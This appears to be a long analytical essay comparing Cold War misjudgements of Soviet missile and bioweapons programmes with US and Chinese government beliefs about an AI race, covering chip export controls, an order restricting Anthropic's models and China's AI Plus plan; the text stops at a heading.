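In 1961 the Soviet Union had four intercontinental ballistic missiles and the United States had about forty. The historian John Prados gives the Soviet figure in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, as does Day in *Of myths and missiles*.

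The forecasters had almost no information. In August 1960 they could not identify a single operational launch site outside the known test range, so they tried to work out what Soviet leaders would want. In February they had calculated that the Soviet Union would need 400 to 500 missiles on launchers to be fairly sure of crippling the American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites. Most of the agencies thought it would accept fewer, but the Air Force was sure that it wanted "decisive military superiority" and would build enough missiles to get it. The Army's intelligence chief objected that the failure to find launchers was itself evidence, and that ignoring it led to overestimates. He was right, although even the Army and Navy's forecast of 50 was more than ten times the actual number.

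The agencies had already kept this belief once after evidence refuted it. In the mid-1950s they expected the Soviet Union to build about 500 long-range bombers, partly because its air force had repeatedly flown the same planes past foreign visitors at a 1955 air show. CIA economists then showed that the factories couldn't be making that many. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, speaking at the JFK Library, analysts kept the figure of 500 but decided that the Soviet Union must have switched to missiles. This is an example of Jervis's mechanism, because the analysts kept their belief about Soviet aims and changed only the weapon.

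Many people gained from high estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and somebody leaked its estimates to the columnist Joseph Alsop. The Democrats, including John F. Kennedy, used the gap against Eisenhower in the 1960 election. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, also gained for a while. He boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and he told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. He had also recruited an American colonel with access to the secret estimates, so he could find out how well the bluff was working. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had reasons to prefer low estimates, and Kaplan says that other officials took their forecasts less seriously because of this.

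Eisenhower doubted the missile gap, but he couldn't explain why without revealing the U-2, the spy plane that photographed Soviet territory. Congress didn't know the plane existed. When Allen Dulles, the head of the CIA, refused to discuss the latest estimate with senators in 1960, one of them asked him to divide 36 by 12. He answered, and the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had conceded a Soviet lead of three to one.

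The U-2 could cover only part of the Soviet Union, and its flights there ended when Soviet forces shot one down in May 1960. That August the United States recovered the first film from its Corona spy satellites. A year later analysts had good coverage of more than half the areas where Soviet missiles were most likely to be, and they had positively identified three launch complexes, all still under construction. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 launchers (Office of the Historian, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, 1961). They now thought Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and wait for a better model. A CIA essay from 1975 credits spies and intercepted communications, as well as satellites, for the correction.

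Belfield and Ruhl repeat Ellsberg's recollection that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviet Union "exactly four" ICBMs. The declassified text of that September's estimate doesn't contain the figure, and Prados says no American estimate ever did. The estimate was still a large correction, though less exact than Ellsberg's figure suggests.

The Air Force still wouldn't accept it. Its intelligence chief thought there were about 50 launchers, partly because "the USSR's current aggressive foreign policy indicates a substantial ICBM capability". In fact Khrushchev was acting aggressively to hide how few missiles he had. The historian Tim Naftali, who has studied the Soviet records, says Soviet leaders weren't seeking the ability to strike first and feared that the United States would attack them.

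### Why the missiles kept coming

The American build-up continued after the gap disappeared. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, set out his plans in a 1961 draft memo, *Recommended Long Range Nuclear Delivery Forces 1963-1967*. He put the Soviet force at 25 to 50 launchers and saw no crash programme. Yet he wanted to increase American ICBMs and submarine missiles from 122 in mid-1961 to 1,887 in mid-1967, including 900 Minuteman ICBMs in protected silos. The Air Force wanted 2,300 Minutemen in silos.

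McNamara had reasons for the build-up that didn't depend on the missile gap. He expected the Soviet Union to have 200 to 400 ICBMs by mid-1964, and he wanted a force that could survive an attack and then hit Soviet bases as well as cities. He turned down the Air Force's larger plan because it would add little, and he opposed building a force able to disarm the Soviet Union because that might provoke an arms race. But in a later comment published by the Office of the Historian, an official noted that McNamara's arguments kept changing while his numbers stayed the same. The official suspected that the numbers were the fewest the armed services would accept. Naftali likewise says that when Kennedy asked why he had to buy so many missiles, the answer was political.

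The plans then proved hard to cut. In *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*, budget director Kermit Gordon wrote that a force with 950 Minuteman missiles would virtually meet the goal of assured destruction by 1969, even on pessimistic assumptions. Yet he proposed only to slow the programme slightly and kept the target of 1,200 for 1969. The government eventually stopped at 1,000.

Correcting the error also did unintended harm. In October 1961 the deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced in a speech that the United States was well ahead. Naftali believes that this public exposure led Khrushchev to apply pressure all over the world in 1962, which resulted in the Cuban missile crisis. The Kennedys could have used their private channel to Khrushchev to tell him they knew he was bluffing. Historians can't be sure that a private message would have worked better, but a government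 that exposes a rival's bluff should expect the rival to look for another way to seem strong.

By the Mearsheimer-Rosato test, the intelligence agencies did quite well. They shared their evidence, recorded dissents and consulted outside experts, and in *What was the Missile Gap?* the CIA calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". But the agencies argued mostly about missile numbers. Kaplan says that hardly anyone questioned the assumption that the Soviet Union wanted to be able to strike first. The test permits this because the agencies agreed on the assumption. The public debate was much worse, because the highest estimates leaked while the evidence against them stayed secret. After September 1961, bad information was no longer the main problem. McNamara still had a case for more missiles, but to the extent that he chose the number to satisfy the armed services, his choice fits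 Glaser's idea of suboptimal arming.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons programme on 25 November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stockpiles in 1971 and 1972. In April 1972 both superpowers signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. But the Soviet leadership had approved a huge expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014). If that date is right, the Soviet Union signed a treaty it had already decided to break. Its programme grew to between 40 and 50 research and production sites, with reserve factories that could have begun producing thousands of tons of biological weapons within a year.

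Belfield writes that Soviet officials cheated at least partly because they assumed the United States would. American agencies had given them grounds for suspicion. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false reports about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement they used a double agent to claim that the programme was continuing in secret. The CIA and the National Security Council found out only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of the year.

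It is much less clear that any of this affected the Soviet decision. In their 2012 history of the programme, Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote that the operation may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a more specific claim from the same book, that Soviet officials appear to have made more anthrax because they wrongly believed the United States was doing so. But two years later, Leitenberg concluded from his interviews with former Soviet officials and scientists that the false reports had not influenced the decision to violate the treaty. The Communist Party papers available to him never mention the reports.

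Those papers date from 1986 to 1992, long after the decision, and the papers from 1971 are still secret, so the omission is weak evidence. Leitenberg could also be right about the false reports even if Soviet leaders did believe in an American programme, since they would have distrusted Washington without a double agent. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention that Soviet biologists said they put performance ahead of safety because they feared the United States would catch up. That suggests the biologists' fear was real, but it doesn't show why the leadership gave the order.

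There are other explanations. The Soviet Union started its first biological weapons programme in 1928, when no other country had one. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, adds that Soviet biology had fallen badly behind by about 1970, and that scientists "play[ed] the military card" to get genetic engineering into the country. This resembles Snyder's account of groups that exaggerate a foreign danger to win support for their own projects.

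In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. A team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson later documented at least 66 deaths. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the wrong year for the accident, 1982, and say it killed more than 100 people. The Soviet government blamed infected meat, and no Russian leader admitted that the military was responsible until 1992. The programme continued for more than a decade after the accident, though an accident on this scale might have made the leadership question what the weapons were for. Soviet forces couldn't deliver them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

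If Soviet leaders did think the Americans were cheating, very little could have changed their minds. Britain had proposed on-site inspections for the treaty, but the two superpowers removed them from the text. Satellites can photograph a missile site, but a germ weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory. Soviet spies never found a secret American programme, but a suspicious official could always say that the Americans had hidden it well. The Army's intelligence chief had faced the same kind of argument in 1960, until photographs settled the matter.

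Soviet leaders also had trouble learning the truth about their own government. Leitenberg writes that military officials habitually lied to Mikhail Gorbachev and the Politburo, the party's top committee. Gorbachev knew that the programme existed, but he denied it to American and British leaders and failed to close it. A government whose officials lie to its leaders fails Mearsheimer and Rosato's test, whatever those leaders believe about the enemy. That verdict may not apply to 1971, because nobody outside Russia knows what the Politburo discussed then. Of the three cases, this one gives the least support to the idea that bad information about a rival drove the race.

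### How far these cases apply to AI

Belfield hopes his stories will lead experts to check whether a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint themselves. He also asks them to be wary of secrecy and not to give up their influence too easily. One reader objected that the atomic scientists had used their influence very effectively, but because of a false belief. Belfield replied that scientists can also leave once they learn that there is no race, as Rotblat did. Leaving would matter in AI only if many researchers did it at once, since Rotblat's departure alone changed nothing.

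No one, including Belfield, has shown that governments usually overestimate their rivals. Belfield says he picked his cases to illustrate a danger, and he mentions a mistake in the other direction. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it had one four years after Hiroshima. Wohlstetter (1974) argued that the three years of the missile gap were the exception, and that for much longer afterwards the United States underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. A government that dismissed every warning of a race because of the missile gap would be relying on a single analogy.

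A larger difference is how well experts understood the weapons. American leaders were wrong about how close Germany was to a bomb, and later about how many missiles the Soviet Union had and what it wanted them for, but the atomic bomb and the ICBM worked more or less as experts expected. With ASI, governments could be wrong about a rival's progress, arsenal and intentions, and also about whether the weapon would give anyone a decisive military advantage. Belfield and Ruhl add that software is harder to verify than a missile. They cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that a country could easily fake progress in AI and send its rivals chasing abilities that don't exist. Photographs exposed Khrushchev's bluff after about four years, but they couldn't expose a faked AI model.

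Finally, Western suspicions that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme were correct. The accident at Sverdlovsk gave Western governments a strong hint, but they learned how big the programme was only after the director of a Soviet laboratory defected to Britain in 1989 and others followed. They responded by pressing Gorbachev to close it, on as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991, rather than by restarting their own programmes. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed. The pressure only partly worked, because Russia never opened its three main military laboratories to foreign inspectors. But the United States could hold back despite a real rival programme because Nixon's government had already concluded that biological weapons added little to a country with nuclear ones.

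## What the United States government believes and does

Historians learned what American leaders thought about Soviet missiles from secret estimates that the government released decades later. Comparable papers about AI will probably stay secret for years, so outsiders have to judge by what officials say and do. Officials' actions are stronger evidence than their words, because acting requires them to give something up, while their statements are usually meant to persuade someone, such as voters, companies or the Chinese government. But the same action can follow from different beliefs, as the first American controls on AI chips show.

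### Chips as a military problem

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, limited China's ability to buy or make advanced chips and to build supercomputers. Its aim, quoted in *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), was "to protect U.S. national security and foreign policy interests". *Export Controls* (2024), by Congress's auditors at GAO, gives modelling nuclear explosions as an example of a military use of such chips. BIS tightened the rules in October 2023, citing China's military modernisation in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. When BIS added more controls in December 2024, national security adviser Jake Sullivan spoke of keeping American technology away from adversaries who would use it against the United States.

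An official could support these export controls while believing only that good chips help a country build good weapons. BIS issued the first rule almost two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a government worried about nuclear modelling would have wanted it even if AI had stopped improving that week. But a government that feared a Chinese superintelligence would also have started by restricting chips, because nobody expects to build superintelligence without a great many of them. An official in Beijing could therefore have read the controls as the first move in an AI race, even if nobody in Washington meant them that way.

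Just before leaving office in January 2025, President Biden went further and limited AI chip exports to more than 100 countries. The Trump administration cancelled the rule in May, days before it would have taken effect, saying it "would have stifled American innovation" (ABC News, *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*). Chipmakers had argued that customers would turn to China if they couldn't buy American chips. The administration accepted this argument and treated foreign sales as a source of national strength, whereas Biden's officials had seen them mainly as a leak risk.

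### What "winning" meant

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". The plan described a race for "global dominance" and compared it to the race to the Moon. But in the passage that Arbel and Tokson quote, the benefits of winning are fairly ordinary. The White House wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broadly in wealth and military strength. A country that came second in such a race would be poorer and weaker than it had hoped, but it would still have its nuclear deterrent and could try again.

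The administration also wanted more open models, which anyone can download, despite concerns that they could help Beijing, according to Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). Promoting them is a sensible way to make American software the world's standard, but it would be a very strange policy for a government that thought the next few generations of models would lead to a weapon that could disarm China.

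Individual officials have sounded more like Aschenbrenner. Vice President Vance warned that if the United States paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means that an AI system does what people want. In terms of the earlier games, Hegseth was putting a high value on winning and little weight on loss of control. But he said it while ordering the armed forces to adopt AI, so he may have been thinking of unreliable military software rather than a superintelligence that nobody could switch off.

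Senator Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, warned that a country that lagged in AI would fall behind "economically, militarily, scientifically, educationally". He was describing a general decline, not the effect of a decisive weapon. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, said when announcing a hearing that the way to beat China was to outrace it in innovation and spare American developers European-style rules. People who already dislike regulation have good reason to talk about a race whether or not they expect it to have a winner, so remarks like his are weak evidence of what they think AI will do.

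### Selling the H200

The chip sales are harder to reconcile with the racing argument than anything officials have said. In the spring of 2025 Trump tightened the limits on the H20, a chip that the Biden administration had let Nvidia sell to China. By July his officials had approved its sale again. Semafor linked the reversal to trade talks with Beijing. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, called it a huge mistake, while his colleague Todd Young worried that a ban could help Chinese chipmakers.

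In December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much better chip though not its best. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption against such sales with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States or reduce supplies to American customers. Buyers had to screen their own users, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25 percent tariff as the chips passed through the country. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said that sales under these conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", which is the language of the Action Plan.

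The House Foreign Affairs Committee later published what BIS had approved by 11 May 2026. The figures below, for the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's competitor AMD, come from WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* and Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*:

| Buyer | Chips requested | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies at the time? |
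|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | 150,000 | Yes |
| Alibaba | about 950,000 | 75,000 | No, but listed in June |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 43,000 | No, but listed in June |
| BYD | 4,000 | 4,000 | No, but listed in June |
| All buyers with Chinese ties | over 3.4 million | 879,868 | |

An official who believed the racing argument would probably not have signed these licences. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October. Even if we assume, very generously, that the whole sum was a gain to the United States and that losing a race to ASI would cost only one year of American output, roughly $30 trillion, the sales were worth making only if they raised the chance of losing by less than 1 in 12,500. It is hard to see how an official could be that confident about several hundred thousand AI chips.

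Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that selling chips to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, while a ban pushes them to build their own. If Huang is right, the sales make China less likely to win, and even a government racing for ASI should approve them. Amodei and many members of Congress think he is wrong. So far nobody has really tested the theory, because Beijing has kept most of the chips out. Financial Express reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

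Then, on 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China, without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The rule allowing case-by-case approval is still in effect. Huang defended the sales to lawmakers again at the start of December, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026).

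The administration never let Nvidia sell China its more advanced Blackwell chips, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's edge. Selling older products while holding back the best ones is a reasonable way to stay ahead in a market, but it gives much less protection against a rival trying to build ASI, because the rival can make up for older chips by using more of them and paying for the electricity.

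### The order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 BIS used its powers against an American company, Anthropic, which had just released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It ordered the company to cut off access to them for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

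The official letter didn't specify the danger. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to do hacking-related work. RANE (2026), a risk analysis firm, says Amazon's report made the White House worry about China getting hold of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. A senior official told Politico anonymously that the administration had acted only after begging the company for hours to cooperate.

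BIS made exceptions for some trusted partners on 26 June, and Fable became available again on 1 July. Mythos remained available only to approved American organisations. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and coordinate with the government on future models.

BIS had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers by May, and a month later it cut off Anthropic's customers everywhere, apparently for fear of China. These decisions make more sense if officials were worried about hacking in the next few months, because a model can help an attacker the same day, while using chips to build a better model takes a long time. They look contradictory if the worry was that China would build ASI, because chips would help it do so far more than a subscription to Fable would. So the order suggests that some officials had become seriously alarmed about existing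 AI, and it is weak evidence that they were thinking about superintelligence.

It is also not how one would expect a government to treat a company it was relying on to win a race. Some of Anthropic's researchers lost access to its best models overnight. Katzke and Futerman had warned that tight security could drive away the people a race depends on, and an order that singles out foreign staff seems likely to do that. Still, reserving Mythos for approved Americans is the closest the government has come to treating a model as a strategic weapon.

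Ten days before the order, Trump had signed another one that set up a "voluntary" scheme for government review of new models and ruled out compulsory licences. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the scheme led to licensing anyway. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request on 26 June, and released it widely only after the administration agreed in July. Conner (2026) adds in *The Many Open Questions* that the details of the scheme were still secret in October, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered. The scheme does show officials learning from events, much as Aschenbrenner forecast. Conner traces the whole process to Anthropic's announcement in April that an earlier version of Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. But hacking is only a small part of what Aschenbrenner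 expected officials to learn about.

### How far ahead does Washington think it is?

Officials don't agree on whether the United States is comfortably ahead. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" in AI. Two days later Representative Brian Mast compared America to a superhero and China to a supervillain, and Senator Jim Banks said the United States couldn't afford to lose (Quaggin 2026, *US ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest*).

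Trump sounded much more relaxed in September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", and said some people put it at two. He also said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He has also proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which Rendall and colleagues quote. They cite a *New York Times* report from the same month, in whose headline Trump says that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. If that is his view, he doesn't deny that AI could be dangerous, but thinks a president like him can manage the danger.

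The White House now prefers the term "super intelligence", and after the summit it said that Xi had agreed to use it too. Trump uses the term for AI in general, and explained that he likes it because "artificial means it's fake". An official document about "super intelligence" may therefore be about chatbots, and the term alone doesn't show that Washington has adopted the racing argument.

The government's own testers measured a smaller lead. In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, it found that another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, was about as good overall as Claude Opus 4.6, an American model released about six months earlier. Both figures appear in the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*.

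An estimate like the second one depends on finding an American model that performs about as well as the new Chinese one and counting the months between them. The result depends on the end date. Opus 4.6 came out in February and GLM-5.2 in mid-June, only about four months apart, but the figure of six months seems to run roughly to the date of CAISI's judgement. The result also depends on the test. In July another Chinese model, Kimi K3, took first place on a major coding leaderboard, ahead of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, but a model can lead in coding and trail elsewhere. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief puts the gap at only two to three months, without explaining the figure.

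Trump may know of stronger models that companies haven't released, which CAISI's figures don't include. He might also have meant chips, where the American lead is larger. But he was speaking to reporters on the day Xi went home, with more talks to come, so he had good reason to exaggerate.

Suppose Trump believes the United States leads by more than a year. Aschenbrenner wanted a long lead so that the United States could slow down for safety. Trump draws the opposite conclusion. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, and he suspects that people who want to slow AI development want to stop America's progress. A lead of more than a year would remove the usual excuse for rushing, but he wants to rush anyway. If the lead is really closer to six months, he has less time to change his mind than he thinks.

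### Treasury writes Commerce's rule

On 12 November Huang resigned from Nvidia after revelations about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms. American investigators suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on 23 November with Trump's support.

In the days between, the government restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries' data centres. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will give Chinese customers remote use of computing power above a set threshold, and data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant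 Computing Power* (2026) explains.

In its announcement, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce official, called this unprecedented, according to UA.News' *US restricts Chinese companies’ remote access to AI chips*. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes it as a sign of how divided the agencies were. Bessent had already complained publicly that Commerce was too slow to act against Megaspeed, and said that the Pentagon and the State Department had wanted action for months. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have delayed to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said that he understood both sides, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. Commerce responded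 that it had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024.

Treasury and Commerce are not clearly divided over whether the United States is in an AI race. Bessent had called China getting ahead the biggest risk in AI, but later that week he said that sales of older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, WFTV reports. He was content to keep a rule under which BIS had approved hundreds of thousands of chips for Chinese companies. He and Lutnick disagreed about closing a loophole, and neither argued in public as though the loser of the race would be at the winner's mercy.

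### Three ways to read the record

The Cipher Brief describes the United States as chasing superintelligence "in pursuit of permanent dominance". The speeches, Trump's refusal to slow down and the restrictions on Mythos give this some support. But a government that expected superintelligence to decide everything would probably not promote open models or license the H200 for companies that the Pentagon had linked to the Chinese military. It would also be unlikely to leave the work to private investors, which the same article says Washington is doing.

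The record looks more like that of a government seeking a general lead in technology and trade. Such a government would try to sell American products everywhere, keep the best chips and the machines that make them at home, and regulate as little as possible. It could also allow some chip sales to get a trade deal. This explains most of what happened in 2025 and the first months of 2026, but not why the administration abruptly switched off one of America's most successful AI products.

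It helps to stop treating the government as a single mind, as Allison advised. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term usually kept for foreign adversaries, while Commerce had an agreement with the same company to test its models before release. Commerce issued the June order, and Treasury helped write Commerce's rule in November. Before BIS settled the terms of the H200 sales, Nvidia passed it comments from the Chinese buyers, according to a congressional summary described in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. Policy made this way depends on who is in charge of an issue and what is in the news. Still, bureaucratic conflict can't be the whole explanation, since two very different administrations have refused to sell China the most advanced chips.

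It seems most likely that the American government broadly wants a commercial and military lead, and that its agencies disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how to get one. Some officials may privately accept the racing argument, but the government as a whole has not acted on it. That could change quickly. If the White House came to accept the argument, it would probably start by ending the sale of older chips and discouraging open models, then put public money into a single project and keep that project's research secret. These steps would suggest a new belief about ASI if they followed a jump in what AI could do, but quarrels between agencies would be the better explanation if they followed a scandal or a change of personnel.

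The files on the H200 licences could settle part of this sooner. BIS must have had some view of what nearly 880,000 chips would do for Chinese AI. An estimate of how many months the chips would save a Chinese laboratory, weighed against the benefits of the sale, would show that officials had thought about the race and judged the risk acceptable. If the files cover only market share and tariffs, officials probably never considered the race. Lutnick has agreed to testify about the approvals after Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, threatened him with a subpoena, according to International Business Times UK's *'Potentially Telling'*. Senators could ask him whether officials weighed the effect on the race before approving the sale.

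## What China's leadership believes and does

China's leaders argue in private and publish what they have agreed, while in the United States officials brief reporters against each other and a Senate committee can threaten a commerce secretary with a subpoena. Outsiders therefore have to use plans, speeches, company statements and the government's decisions about money and chips to judge whether China's leaders are racing to build superintelligence. Most of this evidence suggests that the government wants to use AI throughout the economy and stop depending on American technology, but isn't in a hurry to build superintelligence. The evidence about some Chinese companies suggests that they are in a hurry to build it, and officials now write about advanced AI with more alarm than they did a few years ago.

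### A plan to put AI everywhere

China's cabinet, the State Council, set out the country's main AI policy, "AI Plus", in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (August 2025). The policy covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. Much of it is practical, with passages on crop breeding, care for the elderly, virtual teachers and bidding for public contracts.

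The State Council set a target "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The rate refers to the use of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices, including phones, cars, robots, home appliances and wearables, not to the share of the economy that will run on AI. A bilingual version of the plan, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the Artificial Intelligence Initiative*, refers more loosely to "applications such as" these. *Intelligent everything*, an Australian analysis from the United States Studies Centre, points out that officials have given no guidance on how they will measure the rate. The 70 percent target may be easy to reach if they count new phones and cars with AI features, but it is a long way off if they count people, because the 500 million Chinese who had used AI products by June 2026 are little more than a third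 of the population.

High Capacity, a newsletter, notes that the plan doesn't directly mention AGI, and neither did Xi Jinping at a study session on AI held by the Politburo, the party's top policy body. The plan does set targets for smart appliances in 2030, which a government would have little reason to do if it expected superintelligence to settle everything within a few years.

But parts of the plan would also suit a race. The State Council wants breakthroughs in "ultra-large-scale intelligent computing cluster technology" and new designs for the underlying models. Training a frontier model takes huge clusters, but serving several hundred million users also takes a lot of computing power, and the plan doesn't show which purpose came first.

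Some Chinese experts think AI competition is a contest to spread the technology. In *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*, Ma (2026) reports a talk in which Wu Jiangxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering called AI competition a marathon with a blurred finish line. Wu expects the country that puts AI to use most efficiently to win, regardless of who makes the breakthrough. This is nearly the opposite of Aschenbrenner's theory, in which the first state to reach ASI wins. Wu's view also has an advantage under Mearsheimer and Rosato's test, which requires evidence, because a government can check whether AI is making its factories more productive long before anyone builds ASI.

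### Whose idea is the race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks of frontier AI, concludes in "The Most Dangerous Fiction" that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). His Wire China article *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

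Rendall and colleagues agree that much of the lobbying comes from American technology companies, though they think some of those involved are sincere. They compare the companies to the arms makers and armed services in Snyder's account, which exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit. This self-interest is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false. The US Air Force benefited from warnings of a missile gap that didn't exist, while Western officials who suspected a secret Soviet biological weapons programme were right.

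China's openness is better evidence that its leadership is not racing for ASI. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race, and Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models. Xi firmly backed open source when he spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, a discussion among staff of a newsletter on Chinese technology. Openness does help a country that is behind, since it attracts developers and undercuts its rival's prices, and Beijing could end it at any time. But a leader who thought that the next few models would decide the balance of power probably would not want his rival to have free copies of them.

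### The evidence for a race

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an article on AI that got wide attention abroad. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint (2026) summarised it as calling AI the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. In Cowhig's (2026) translation, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, Chen calls AI the "main arena of global technological competition" and says that the great powers now compete over it strategically, but he doesn't name the United States in that sentence. He plainly had it in mind, because he singled out hacking models from Anthropic and OpenAI as threats to Chinese infrastructure, according to The New Indian Express' *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*.

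Chen clearly believes in a rivalry over AI, but it is less clear that he believes in the prize that the racing argument describes. In China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026), his military point is that algorithms increasingly determine how accurate strikes are and could influence who wins a battle. He had already written an article about AI warfare in April, according to MLex's *China intelligence chief flags AI warfare as key front in tech rivalry* (2026). Better targeting matters a great deal in a war, but it falls far short of disarming a nuclear power. Chen also wants an "application-oriented" AI policy, which is the language of AI Plus. He runs an intelligence service, so he would probably write about foreign threats whatever the rest of the leadership thought.

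Chinese companies sound much more like they are racing to AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from April 2025 on whether China is racing to AGI, quotes both men. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that said talk of superintelligence was just starting in China and some Americans had begun to notice it.

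The clearest case is Z.AI, also called Zhipu. Mint reports that its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July 2026 that the company would work for the next two years on AI systems that can improve themselves. In the racing argument, self-improvement is the step that would turn a small lead into a large one. Tang also promised to spend billions of dollars on understanding how AI makes decisions, so he seems to take both the goal and the danger seriously.

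Other companies use "AGI" to mean something less ambitious. The Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese laboratories define AGI as AI "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, justified pursuing it by arguing that wages make up half of the world's output, so AI that could do most human work would create the world's largest industry. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that makes fun of the hype, and advises anyone asking about China and AGI to first specify which people and which meaning of AGI they have in mind.

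### ChinaTalk's debate, and what has changed since

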